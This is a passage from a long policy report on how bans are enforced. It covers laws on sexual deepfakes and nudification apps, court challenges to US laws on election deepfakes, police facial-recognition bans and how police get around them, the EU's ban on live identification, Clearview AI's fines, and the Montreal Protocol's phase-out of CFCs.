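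App stores can remove these apps quickly when they want to. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, though many probably came from people who wanted an ordinary photo editor. Both stores deleted most of the apps. ISD still found many nudifiers in March by searching for common terms, but the same searches in June returned nothing.

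This is a clear fall in availability, and it came months before the EU ban applied. But ISD searched for words such as "undress", so it could only find apps that were openly marketed for that purpose. Its search would miss a face-swapping app with a bland name, and online forums recommend such apps for the same purpose. To find them, a store would have to test what each app does, which takes much longer than searching its description.

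The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Companies will mostly want to know what counts as an adequate safeguard. In the meantime, a small developer has little guidance beyond the regulation's own list.

### Objections to the EU ban

Many national authorities could not yet enforce the ban when the European Parliament approved it in June 2026. Soares reported that member states had designated eight authorities by then, and that even these had limited powers until their national parliaments passed laws. Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, said her office had the skills but not the legal authority. She named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that were ready.

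The Commission's AI Office can fill part of this gap. Its remit, described in ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), should include Grok, because xAI also built the underlying model. Victims can also sue directly, and data protection authorities can use their existing powers. But the typical nudification site is a small business that uses someone else's model, so enforcement falls to the national authorities that are least prepared.

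Many of these businesses are outside the EU or hide where they are. The law still applies to anyone who supplies a system to people in the EU, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator is difficult. Regulators who cannot find the operator can still contact the large, identifiable companies that these sites depend on. Of ten leading nudifiers that Indicator examined, five used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and six let customers log in with a Google account. Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools in 2025.

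Targeting payments is less effective than it looks. ISD found that some sites display familiar card logos but convert the payment into cryptocurrency, so the bank may never learn what its customer bought. Others accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's internal currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Telegram also hosts nudification bots, and when it removes one, the operator quickly puts up another. Some bots tell users in advance where to find the replacement.

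Open-weight image models are a harder problem because users can remove their safeguards and run the models out of sight of app stores, payment companies and regulators. Hobbyists also train small add-ons that let a model reproduce a particular person's face. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable add-ons of this kind for real people.

The law is meant to put responsibility on whoever removes a model's safeguards. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) also recommended this approach in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They worried that if developers were liable for everything users did with a model, nobody would dare to release one openly. Under the final text, a developer who releases an open model with decent safeguards should not be liable if defeating them takes significant technical changes. Someone who strips out the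 safeguards and publishes the result becomes a supplier of a banned system. Regulators could therefore pursue websites that host modified models, but would find it very hard to reach a person who modifies a model and keeps it private.

How much this matters depends on how many people would install the free tools themselves. The commercial sites attract customers because using them requires no skill or powerful computer. A schoolboy acting on impulse might give up if the first page of search results offered only installation guides. Nobody has measured how many people would give up, and the free tools get easier to install every year.

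Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, told Soares that the ban sets a high threshold for victims because it protects only people who can be identified. But the EU takes its test for this from data protection law, and the test is fairly generous, since a name, a location or an online identifier can be enough without a face. The requirement also keeps the law from banning pornography about invented people, a ban that would be much harder to justify as protecting anyone's privacy. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, objected that some Muslim women would experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, but the ban doesn't cover it because it isn't sexually explicit.

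### Enforcement and effects so far

The EU ban has applied for only a few days, so there are no fines or traffic figures yet. The US Take It Down Act has been in force longer, and by mid-June 2026 prosecutors had won the first conviction under it and brought another case, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). They had also seized two web domains that published fake nudes of famous women. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey said the sites held hundreds of thousands of images and videos, TechSpot reports.

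The seizure partly answers the objection about foreign hosts. American investigators shared their evidence with France through an international convention on cybercrime, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the Department of Justice. This worked because both countries considered the conduct a crime and were willing to commit police time to it. But the process is slow, and it removed only two sites.

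Large platforms seem to have complied with the easiest part of the removal duty, which is giving people a way to report an image. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms and found that all but Apple's App Store had one by the deadline. It did not test how often platforms remove the pictures within 48 hours.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, though the Act is not well suited to them. It requires platforms to remove pictures that users have posted, but a site that only returns a picture to its customer may display nothing for a victim to report. The FTC can make such a site build a complaints form, but it is much less clear that the agency can use this law to close the site.

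The most careful study of the Act's early effects found no drop in activity. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared activity on three forums before and after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off.

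The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each forum's deepfake section, they built a weighted average of the forum's other pornography sections that matched the deepfake section's activity before the two events. For example, if the deepfake section had behaved like 60% of one section plus 40% of another, they used the same mixture to predict its activity without the events. The estimated effect is any later gap between the predicted and actual counts.

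Activity on all three forums was higher than predicted. One gained about 737 deepfake posts a week and 111 newly active contributors. On a second, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while posts tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly. A board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

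Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity elsewhere rather than suppressing it. This has happened before, as MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake forum. But their claim that the bill caused the increases is too strong. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have boosted the deepfake sections and done little for ordinary pornography, so better software could account for the difference they attribute to the bill. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for much of April.

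The study also covers only the threat of enforcement, because its data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking posts down. The study is good evidence that passing a law and losing one large site did not produce a lasting fall, but it does not measure the effect of the 48-hour rule since then.

Figures for nudification tools point the same way but are weaker evidence. Indicator found that visits to its ten leading nudifiers rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted nearly 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. ISD's later count was 40.1 million visitors across 181 sites, but that search was much wider, so the two counts do not show that traffic doubled. A fair test of the EU ban would follow a fixed list of sites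 through 2027 and compare their European traffic with traffic from countries without a ban.

### Election deepfakes in American courts

The main argument for banning election deepfakes is that a convincing fake released two days before a vote can reach millions of people before anyone shows that it is false, and the election can't easily be run again. More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, though many allow them if they are labeled. The EU has also required labels on deepfakes in general since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

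California enacted stricter laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and recipients of a deceptive deepfake sue anyone who knowingly spread it with malice in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to block such material during that period and to label some of what they did not block. The laws followed a dispute over a parody advertisement by Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to describe her as incompetent. Elon Musk shared the video, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal. Kohls sued as soon as Newsom signed the laws.

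A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and speech does not lose that protection just because it is false. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was important, but he found the law far too broad and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It covered anything deceptive that was likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or prospects, including a great deal of satire.

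California had allowed parody if it carried a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text on screen. Kohls showed that the label would fill nearly the whole picture on his video, which would ruin the joke. Mendez also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as answering a fake with the truth or relying on existing defamation law. That argument is weaker if a correction comes too late, as it may, but a lawsuit may also come too late.

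Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. Mendez ruled that it overrode California's blocking requirement, so he did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. The Take It Down Act avoids this obstacle because Congress passed it, and Congress can impose new duties on platforms despite its own earlier law.

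Unlike California's laws, Minnesota's makes it a crime to spread an election deepfake. Kohls challenged it too, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. She found that Kohls's videos were obvious parody, which the law doesn't cover, and that Franson had delayed too long before suing to show that she urgently needed protection. An appeals court agreed. Those rulings left open whether the law is constitutional. X brought a broader challenge in April 2025, using both of the arguments that defeated California's laws.

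Narrower rules have had fewer problems. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The federal communications regulator fined the consultant responsible $6 million under an existing rule against faking a caller's number. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The fine did not depend on what the fake Biden said about politics, so the regulator did not have to decide whether the message was satire.

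### South Korea's 90-day ban

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers making or sharing realistic AI-generated video, images or audio for campaign purposes, and offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000). Labelled deepfakes are allowed earlier in the campaign, but not during those 90 days. American states would struggle to defend such a flat ban in court.

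The ban applies even to flattering fakes that the candidate has approved. Yoon Suk Yeol's winning 2022 presidential campaign used an official AI avatar of him to answer voters' questions, which would now be illegal in the last three months before an election. Including approved fakes makes the rule simpler to enforce, because officials only have to decide whether a clip is a realistic AI product and whether it is campaigning, not whether it deceived anyone or whom it helped.

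The National Election Commission looks for violations itself, using detection software and staff who monitor social media, and asks platforms to delete what it finds. It dealt with about 390 deepfakes before the parliamentary election of April 2024. Before the presidential election of June 2025, it made more than 10,000 deletion requests, even though Yoon's removal from office had forced an early election with only about two months to campaign.

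These counts show that the commission is working hard, but they are weak evidence of compliance. Between the two counts, the tools became far better and cheaper, and the commission may have started searching more thoroughly. Presidential races also attract more attention. Removal counts leave out every fake the monitors missed, so without an estimate of the total, more than 10,000 deletions could be most of the deepfakes or hardly any of them. The counts also don't show whether the removals left voters better informed.

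South Koreans may accept the rule partly because the country already regulates campaigning tightly. For example, the official campaign period is only about three weeks for presidential elections and two for parliamentary ones.

### Why sexual deepfakes are easier to ban

A regulator enforcing a ban on sexual deepfakes mainly has to determine whether the person in the picture agreed to it, and can do so without deciding whether the picture is true, funny or fair. Under a ban on election deepfakes, someone usually has to judge, often within hours, whether a clip is deceptive or satirical and whether it might damage a candidate. The officials who make that judgement may owe their jobs to one of the candidates.

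A ban on nudification tools also deprives the public of very little, because the few legitimate uses, such as medical images or pictures made with consent, are easy to exempt. Elections have no comparable product to ban, because people make political fakes with the same voice and video software they use for advertisements, translations and jokes. Any rule on election deepfakes therefore requires someone to judge each recording or video individually.

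Bans on sexual deepfakes face weaker opposition than laws on election deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. In Europe, the nudifier ban was one of the most widely supported parts of an otherwise contentious package. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on it, told Soares that the cost to most AI companies would be minimal because they already block such images. The people who lose most are anonymous site operators and their customers, who are unlikely to campaign in public. Election deepfake laws draw objections from politicians, satirists and X, all of whom can afford to sue or can find someone to pay for it.

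American courts have also been more willing to accept limits on sexual images. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual pictures without consent, even though it applied the same demanding free-speech test that California's election law later failed. That case concerned real photographs, so it does not settle how higher courts will treat synthetic ones. A defendant could argue that a fake reveals nothing private, but it does much the same harm to the person shown when viewers can't tell it from a real photograph. A judge also need not weigh that harm against any contribution to political debate.

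Public agreement makes it easier to pass and keep a ban on sexual deepfakes, but it doesn't make the people who use the tools easier to find. In practice, it helps by getting others to cooperate. French police made an arrest in a case that began in the United States, and two app stores removed products that had been earning them money. An election authority trying to suppress a joke about a candidate could expect much less cooperation.

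## Bans on facial recognition by police

When a city bans its police from using facial recognition, the ban applies to the people who normally enforce the law. Someone else has to detect violations, usually from records that the police keep. American cities have tried such bans since 2019, and the EU's AI Act has banned one form of police facial recognition since February 2025.

### Photo searches and live identification

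Facial recognition software converts pictures of faces into lists of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists. To identify someone, it compares the list from a new picture with those in a database and returns the closest matches.

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a photo search, a detective compares a still image of a suspect, often from a security camera, with mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from social media. In live identification, cameras scan everyone who walks past and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watch list.

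A photo search can return plausible faces even if the culprit isn't in the database, and an officer then has to choose among strangers who look alike. Live identification has the further problem that nearly everyone it scans is innocent. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. If the software recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only one in 5,000 of the others, it sends 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

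### What the American bans forbid

San Francisco passed the first city ban in May 2019. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ban to the false arrest of Denise Green in 2014, after a camera misread her licence plate. City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the software or any information from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Private businesses may still use the software.

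About two dozen state and local governments restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, according to Carrier Management (2022). Studies had found it less accurate on Black people's faces, and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 made politicians more willing to act. Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also banning it in shops, restaurants and other private places open to the public. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time over that measure.

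Some cities wrote exceptions into their bans from the start. Madison, Wisconsin, allowed searches for trafficking victims and missing children, according to *Madison City Council bans use of face surveillance technology*. The acting police chief said such searches, run by partner agencies, had helped officers get 12 children out of trafficking that year. Five council members also wanted an exception for suspects in serious felonies, but the rest voted it down.

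Checks on whether police follow the bans are weak. San Francisco's police report their own use of surveillance technology to the city's elected board once a year. Defendants have good reason to expose an illegal search, but they may not learn of one because police reports rarely mention facial recognition. Prosecutors in most places don't have to disclose a match either, because they treat it as a lead rather than as evidence.

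Penalties are rarer still. Tempe, Arizona, recently passed a stricter ban on a different police tool, automatic licence plate readers. City employees who break that ban can lose their jobs or face civil or criminal penalties, according to FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026).

### Borrowed searches

The easiest way for police to get around a local ban is to ask an agency that doesn't have one. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from other agencies or businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempts software that another government body runs. Council member Ricky Burgess, who voted for the ordinance under protest, told colleagues it was "simply for window dressing".

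EFF, a digital rights group, advises cities to ban police from using facial recognition results as well as the software. San Francisco and Austin had banned both, but officers still asked other agencies to run searches for them. MacMillan (2024), in The Washington Post, found that San Francisco's police had requested at least five such searches since 2019, none of which returned a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

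Austin's police received results from at least 13 facial recognition searches, mostly through one officer in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, whose name detectives passed around. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of faces from social media and other websites. Clearview forbids customers to share access with other agencies, but the officer could paste the results into an email. Austin's ban allows exceptions for imminent danger if the city manager approves them, but the police department said nobody had authorised these searches.

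An agency can also send police a match they didn't explicitly request. In 2020, San Francisco's police circulated a photo of a suspect in a shooting, and a regional intelligence centre ran it through its own software and replied with a name. The police said officers had already recognised the man. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that officers often sent out such photos hoping somebody would run a search. The department called that claim a conspiracy theory.

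Records show few facial recognition searches for police in San Francisco and Austin since those cities' bans. Detroit, which has no ban and fewer people than either city, ran about 100 searches in 2023, judging by figures in Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The bans therefore probably reduced use substantially, unless the records miss most searches, which is possible when officers are hiding them.

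Detroit cut its facial recognition searches by 91%, to nine in 2025, without a ban. In 2024 the city had settled a lawsuit by a man police arrested after a false match, and the settlement forced the department to tighten its rules. A court can enforce the settlement, which may explain why the rules had more effect than an ordinance that the police monitor themselves.

### Repeal when crime rises

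New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, a month after reporters revealed that the city had been using it despite years of denials. Violent crime then rose, and Carrier Management reports that killings over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two years. The mayor, the police and a coalition of more than a hundred businesses and local groups called for repeal, as did the district attorney, Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member.

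In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow facial recognition in investigations of 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape and stalking, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Two council members had wanted a judge to approve each use. The council didn't adopt that safeguard, but a month later it required the police to report their searches.

Those reports gave little support to the promises made before the vote. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) found that the police ran 13 searches over the next nine months. Five produced a possible name. The council's consultant classed two as bad matches, the police arrested somebody else in a third case, and the other two cases were still open. Thirteen searches are too few to show that the technology can't help, but they could hardly have changed the city's murder rate.

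Virginia replaced its ban within about a year. Supporters had passed the original law through a process that gave developers little say, but company lobbyists were prepared in 2022. The new law lets police use software that scores at least 98% in a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups. It forbids live surveillance, and a match alone can't justify a warrant. Misuse by officers can be a misdemeanour, a penalty that San Francisco's stricter law apparently lacks.

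The 98% standard is weaker than it looks because a laboratory test can't reproduce every blurred image a detective might upload and doesn't account for officers picking the wrong candidate.

Elsewhere, bans narrowed or expired without being repealed. Vermont had an almost complete ban but in 2021 added an exception for child sex crimes. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras had an end date, and campaigners failed to make it permanent while news about shoplifting dominated the debate.

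Pressure to loosen the bans has continued despite lower crime. By 2025 the national murder rate may have been the lowest since records began in 1900, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026). The New Orleans police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, still asked for live alerts that year. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she cited the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten prisoners from the local jail. This time the council didn't agree, and the member who had proposed authorising live use withdrew the proposal, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

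### The private camera network in New Orleans

In early 2023, New Orleans police began receiving live facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, with access to about 5,000 cameras across the city. More than 200 cameras compared passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde had compiled. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement.

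The 2022 ordinance required a much slower process. Officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. The ordinance also barred police from using the technology as a general "surveillance tool". By May 2025 this process had contributed to one arrest, while Project NOLA claimed at least 34. Nobody can verify Project NOLA's figure, and a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes exaggerated, but the gap helps explain why officers preferred his alerts. At least four of those arrested faced only non-violent charges. None of the cases appeared in the police's mandatory reports to the council.

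Williams, the district attorney, argued that an alert from Lagarde was no different from a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window. That argument is less convincing because the police did more than receive tips. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the thief. Lagarde found clearer footage and used facial recognition to suggest a name. After the detective got a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watch list, and a camera spotted him a few days later. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the facial recognition.

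Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, two months after the newspaper began asking for records. Officers were still sending Lagarde photos that November, according to emails described in the American Civil Liberties Union's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). The researcher who obtained the emails filed a complaint, which the police dismissed on the grounds that sending someone a photo to search wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police LFR alerts still suspended* reported in December 2025 that officers had regained access to the network, though without live alerts.

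The ordinance also leaves private businesses free to run their own systems and pass the results to police. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a man describes how a casino's system wrongly linked him to a crime. He wrote to the city for months without an answer, and finally got attention because someone at his church knew Eugene Green, the council member who had proposed the 2022 repeal.

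### Bans still in force

In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans in Vermont and in 21 cities and counties. A year later it counted four states, and at least 19 cities in other states, that specifically forbid live identification. Most of the early bans therefore seem to have survived, at least on paper.

San Francisco's ban was still in force in October 2026, but the city's police had started using BriefCam, software that searches hours of video for people and vehicles. The city's version has no face matching, though critics quoted in Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* say it can still filter people by traits such as height, gender and race. Officers could use it to follow someone through a crowd without violating the ban on facial recognition.

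Milwaukee's police department banned its own use of facial recognition in 2026, the day after a public hearing in February, according to Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Police said at the hearing that they had been borrowing searches from other agencies without a formal policy. The hearing drew more than three hours of mostly hostile testimony, and the oversight commission was considering an order to end the practice. A police chief can withdraw such a directive as easily as he issued it. The ban also doesn't undo earlier searches. *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present in Milwaukee’s criminal* (Blake, 2026) reports that some of them remain part of pending court cases.

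### What police gain and who gets hurt

Police say facial recognition gives them leads in cases that would otherwise go unsolved. In FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*, Milwaukee's police union made the usual argument that a match is only a starting point, so a city should supervise the tool rather than remove it. Bambauer, a legal scholar, adds that critics should compare facial recognition with the alternatives, since eyewitnesses also misidentify people and an officer working from a vague description may stop many innocent people.

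The best statistical support comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that murder and other violent felonies fell in cities whose police adopted the technology, relative to other cities, and that racial disparities in arrests did not widen. Cities that adopted it early saw larger falls. Those cities may also have had better-funded police or bought other new tools at the same time, and the New Orleans figures show that some departments rarely run a search. The study measures adoption, so it can't show directly what happens when a city bans a tool its police already use.

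London's police use live identification widely and reported 1,135 arrests from it in 2025. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the police commissioner partly credited the technology for the city's lowest murder rate on record. But murder also fell to a record low in the United States, where almost no city uses live identification, so the technology may have had little to do with London's decline.

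The civil-liberties case starts with wrongful arrests. The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and six of the first seven were Black. The count includes only people who found out why police had suspected them. Nobody knows how many searches American police run, so nobody can calculate an error rate. In WUWM's *Tech policy expert weighs in on Milwaukee facial recognition tech debate* (2026), Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project said that with such poor records, even specialists struggle to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

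A city's ban also can't fully protect its residents from these errors. A sheriff near New Orleans used a false match to obtain a warrant for a Georgia man over stolen purses, and the man spent a week in jail. A ban in his home town wouldn't have stopped the facial recognition search in Louisiana.

Better software would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would strengthen the other main objection, that police could use facial recognition for mass surveillance. A live system that never made a mistake could record everyone who attended a protest, a clinic or a mosque. Stanley argues that once a city has installed such a system to catch criminals, officials will eventually use it against immigrants and activists.

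### The EU ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act forbids police to identify people live in public spaces, but it allows searches of stored images. The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell the systems. It has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
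- finding suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list of crimes includes murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime, so a police force that wanted to run cameras often could probably find a suspect who qualified.

The procedure is meant to prevent this. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. They may search only for specific people, within set limits on time and place. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify the national data protection authority of each use.

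The exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own law adopting them, and each country may choose a narrower version. Without such a law, police have no lawful way to use live identification. This default has had some effect in the Czech Republic, where police switched off a face-matching system at Prague airport in August 2025, six months after the ban began to apply. Sweden's government drafted a law to give its police the exceptions. There seem to be no published figures yet on how often police in the EU have used such exceptions.

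Hungary tested the AI Act's distinction between live and stored images. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Joining a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so live identification would clearly have been illegal. But if police photograph a crowd and search the pictures the next day, they can argue that the ban on live identification doesn't apply. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but it doesn't specify how short the delay must be. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later announced that they would not penalise those who took part.

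Once the Act's postponed high-risk rules take effect, police will also need approval to search stored images, except when first identifying a suspect.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI built its database through untargeted scraping of face images, much like the practice the AI Act now forbids. European regulators had already found that the company broke data protection law by collecting these images without people's knowledge or any legal basis. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million when the company failed to comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

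Clearview appears to have paid none of this. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law doesn't apply to it, much as DeepSeek told the Italian authority. The regulators reply that the law protects anyone in Europe whose behaviour a foreign company monitors. But Clearview has no known European assets for them to seize, and American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. The Dutch authority has therefore considered holding the company's directors personally liable.

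The scraping ban may not help much. It allows larger fines, but they are no easier to collect. The AI Act applies to foreign companies mainly when they supply a system in the EU or when people there use its output, so Clearview may fall outside the Act if it scrapes photos of Europeans but sells searches only to American police.

American litigants have had more leverage over Clearview because it has an office, customers and a bank account in the United States. In 2022 the company settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main database to private companies in the country.

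European regulators can at least act against police forces that use Clearview, because a police force can't claim to be outside its own country's law. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. But a police force pays its fine out of public money, which goes back to the state, so the officers who ran the searches may hardly notice it.

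## International bans: CFCs and autonomous weapons

European regulators can't collect their fines against Clearview because the company has no known assets in Europe. A treaty can solve this kind of problem because every country that joins has to enforce the rule on its own territory. Governments adopted such a treaty for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that homes and factories worldwide relied on. They have discussed one for autonomous weapons since 2014 but still haven't agreed whether the rules should be binding.

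### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing at ground level. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Because CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, manufacturers also came to use them to propel sprays from cans, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

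The same stability lets CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step leaves the chlorine atom unchanged and able to repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another gas binds it. Over Antarctica, a related cycle works much faster. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties, a ring of winter winds traps very cold air there, and clouds that form in the cold amplify the process. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it damages crops and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

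### From the 1974 warning to the Montreal Protocol

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in the journal *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, and manufacturers called the idea speculative. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and the household products company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975.

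In 1978 the United States banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers. This was a use ban, since companies could still make CFCs and put them in refrigerators. Firms complied easily because butane and similar propellants were cheaper, though flammable. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. World CFC production dipped for a few years but was growing again by the mid-1980s, because most other countries kept using CFC sprays and industry everywhere needed more CFCs for cooling, foam and electronics.

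The Vienna Convention, signed in 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling sharply every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, about two weeks before an airborne expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole. Negotiators therefore acted before anyone had firmly linked the Antarctic loss to the theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

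The original protocol set modest limits. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and, by the end of the 1990s, by half. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Later agreements added other chemicals and required licences for imports and exports.

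### What made countries and companies comply

The Montreal Protocol limits what each country produces and consumes, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes, imports 20,000 and exports 50,000 has consumed 70,000. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators, and households could keep the ones they had. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market.

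The availability of substitutes is a common but only partial explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success. Spray cans had substitutes by 1978, but many refrigerants and solvents had no proven replacement when the protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. The phase-out dates guaranteed manufacturers a market for them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the legal scholar Edward Parson also gives much of the credit to the treaty's expert panels, in which industry engineers worked out which uses their companies could give up and how soon.

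Members could exempt a use if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to society, and if it had no feasible substitute. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Manufacturers needed years to reformulate them and get the new versions approved, and the last exemptions ended in the mid-2010s. Because exemptions expired unless members renewed them, each company had to keep explaining why it still needed CFCs.

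Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs. A country that exported refrigerators and refused to join risked losing foreign customers, and it stood to lose more of them as more countries joined.

Poorer countries had a fair complaint, since richer ones had caused most of the damage and now wanted everyone to use more expensive chemicals. China and India stayed out of the treaty until members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. Poorer countries also got later deadlines. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reported that members had agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–29, almost half of it carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year total was a record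 $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion or more, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

A two-thirds majority can also speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus, but a reluctant country knows the others could outvote it.

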